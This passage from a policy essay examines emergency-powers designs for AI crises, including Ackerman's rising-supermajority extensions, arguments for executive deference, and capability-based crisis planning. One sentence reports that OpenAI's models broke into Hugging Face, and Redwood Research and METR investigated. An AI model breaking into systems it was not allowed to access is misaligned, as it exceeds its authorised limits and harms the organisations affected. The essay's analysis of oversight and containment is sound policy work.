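In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a way to limit the powers themselves. He expected the public to demand action after a major terrorist attack, and feared that politicians without temporary powers to use would pass permanent laws instead. Under his plan, an actual attack, but not a warning, would immediately give the president strong temporary powers. The president could act alone for a week or so while Congress met. After that, each extension would last about two months and need a bigger majority than the last, until the requirement reached 80 per cent.

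Suppose Congress has passed such a law for AI emergencies, allowing officials to order cloud companies to identify and suspend customers who are running a named model. The hypothetical attack on forty hospitals happens on 10 January, and the president issues the order that evening.

| Period | Approval needed | House votes needed | Senators who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 17 January | None | None | None |
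| To mid-March | Majority | 218 | 50 |
| To mid-May | 60% | 261 | 41 |
| To mid-July | 70% | 305 | 31 |
| Each later two months | 80% | 348 | 21 |

The January vote is easy because the emergency rooms have only just reopened. By mid-March the hospitals are working normally, and owners of suspended businesses are calling their representatives. The president has to show 261 members of the House and 60 senators what the orders have achieved. Ackerman would give the opposition party control of the committees that oversee the emergency and require the president to share documents with them. These committees could find out how many customers had been identified and how many of them were suspects. Congress as a whole did not have this information about the telephone records programme.

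The rising thresholds would have made a difference in some past cases. The 2006 renewal of the PATRIOT Act had the support of 58 per cent of the House, too few even for Ackerman's second extension. But another attack can quickly produce an overwhelming majority, as the Nice attack did in France.

Ackerman's plan is also poorly suited to open-weight models. He wanted emergency powers mainly to stop a second strike and reassure the public, and both tasks become less urgent with time. But downloaded copies of a model remain, so six months later the president could truthfully say that the danger is the same. Under Ackerman's rules the emergency would probably end anyway, and Congress would have to decide through ordinary legislation what to do about the copies.

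The plan has a serious gap, because a government that cannot win the 80 per cent vote needed to keep a power for two more months could make the same power permanent through an ordinary law. That takes only 218 votes in the House and usually 60 in the Senate, where a minority can otherwise block a vote. France made emergency powers permanent by ordinary law in 2017, and ordinary majorities kept Section 215 in force for years. A president could also bypass the plan by using export controls, which don't require an emergency. The plan would work only if Congress made it the sole legal route to these powers, and a later Congress could change that.

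### Deference, and doubts that rules bind

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, think Congress and the courts should mostly defer to the president in an emergency, because the executive knows more than the other branches and can act faster and in secret. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that every government trades liberty against security, and that a new threat changes the right balance. They doubt the ratchet effect and see no good reason to think that officials make worse decisions when frightened than when complacent.

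If they are right, Ackerman's thresholds could do harm. After six months, 21 senators, possibly representing less than 5 per cent of the population, could end a useful power during a series of attacks.

The evidence from other emergencies partly supports Posner and Vermeule, since a fair share of the countries in the largest study recovered their liberties quickly. But the telephone records programme is a strong argument against deferring to the executive, because judges accepted the programme's value for years without verifying it. The executive's advantage in knowledge is also smaller for AI than for terrorism, since many of the leading experts work for companies, universities and independent evaluators, and officials would need their help to understand an attack.

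Other critics share Ackerman's fear of permanent emergency but doubt that his rules would hold. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to stop fighting after 60 days unless Congress approves. When the deadline passed during the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" and continued it. The National Emergencies Act requires both houses to meet every six months to consider whether to end an emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty. Under Ackerman's plan, an emergency would end if Congress did nothing, whereas a president can now renew a national emergency without asking Congress.

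Posner and Vermeule later argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that public opinion and elections restrain modern presidents much more than law does. This seems to understate the effect of law. Truman gave back the steel mills when the Supreme Court ruled against him, and most declared emergencies have been lawful, though some were lawful only because the rules were loose.

The legal scholar Oren Gross fears that laws expanded to cover an emergency will stay that way afterwards, so he sometimes prefers that officials break the law openly and then ask the public to forgive them. Under this approach, an official who illegally ordered a search of private computers would risk prison unless Congress later approved. The law would not have to be expanded, but a frightened public may forgive too easily, and it cannot judge a search that stays secret.

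David Cole, another legal scholar, objected on moral grounds to Ackerman's willingness to detain people without the evidence that criminal law normally requires, even if the innocent were compensated. His objection would be stronger in an AI emergency if officials detained people just for having downloaded a model.

### Planning before a crisis

Governments usually plan for crises by ranking threats according to likelihood and harm. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Such planning fell short in Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the list of risks from 2008 to 2020 but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

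Mengesha and colleagues start instead from the capabilities a government needs. They collect 28 varied scenarios involving biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and the concentration of power. For each scenario, they ask whether each capability would be relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rate how much it would help and how much harm it would cause.

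The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and relied on the team's own ratings, so the results are tentative. Twelve of the 13 generally needed preparation. Governments could improvise more in biological and cyber crises, where public health and security agencies already exist, than in a loss-of-control crisis. This weakens the case for sweeping new powers after an attack with an open-weight model, since the attack would probably be biological or cyber.

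Coordination between institutions was useful in the widest range of scenarios but decisive in only 4 per cent of them. The ability to contain AI systems already in use was decisive in 32 per cent. When a model's weights are open, a government can contain only the copies it can find, such as those on rented computers. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with steps that need few resources, namely choosing a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking who in the companies and allied governments would take part in the response. They do not say what should trigger the use of any capability, which a government needs to settle to avoid acting too early or too harshly.

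Leicht would begin with legislation and favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would give independent evaluators a formal role. He accepts that Congress might write a better law if it took longer, but thinks officials will gather more power in the meantime and that a law passed after a shock tends to give the executive even more. He supports this with one example, the PATRIOT Act. A weak law passed early could also give companies and officials an excuse to do nothing else.

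Leicht values the evaluators because they would weaken the argument that only intelligence agencies understand the danger. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two independent organisations, Redwood Research and METR, investigated what had gone wrong. If such groups become better than the NSA at testing models, officials will find it harder to justify moving that work into secret. Leicht also wants civilian agencies to keep a role, because Congress can supervise them more easily. He admits that these measures would not stop a government determined to take control. They would help mainly with officials who would rather not take control and would welcome a workable alternative.

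### When the plan makes overreach easier

Preparing for emergencies can also make it easier for a future government to take powers it should not have. In 2015, French officials used an emergency law from the Algerian War against climate activists. Since the Eisenhower administration, American officials have kept draft presidential orders ready for a catastrophe. Early versions provided for censorship and for detaining people the government considered dangerous. The current drafts are secret, so Congress cannot easily object to them before a president signs one.

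Having no plan is dangerous too. Officials who do not know which agency is in charge or what a cloud company can do for them will probably ask for more power than they need. In a crisis, lawmakers may also adopt whatever draft is available, as they partly did in 2001. It is better if that draft is narrow and people have already criticised it in public.

Some preparations are much easier to abuse than others. An aspiring autocrat would have little use for a hospital's spare computer system, a stock of protective masks or a practised routine for installing software fixes, but would find a tested system for cutting named customers off from cloud computers very useful. The rating method of Mengesha and colleagues can separate the two kinds to some extent, because it scores the harm that each capability does to third parties. A government can then choose to develop only those that take money and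 effort but harm no one else. But the ratings assume a competent government, and a power that looks harmless under the officials who design it may not be harmless under their successors.

Planning exercises also tend to end once officials have contained the attack. A plan for an AI emergency could cover the following months, with a date for restoring service to suspended customers, a named judge to hear their complaints, and an order to delete the records that officials had collected. Officials could rehearse these steps too, and the opposition party could take part, since it might be in office when the emergency came.
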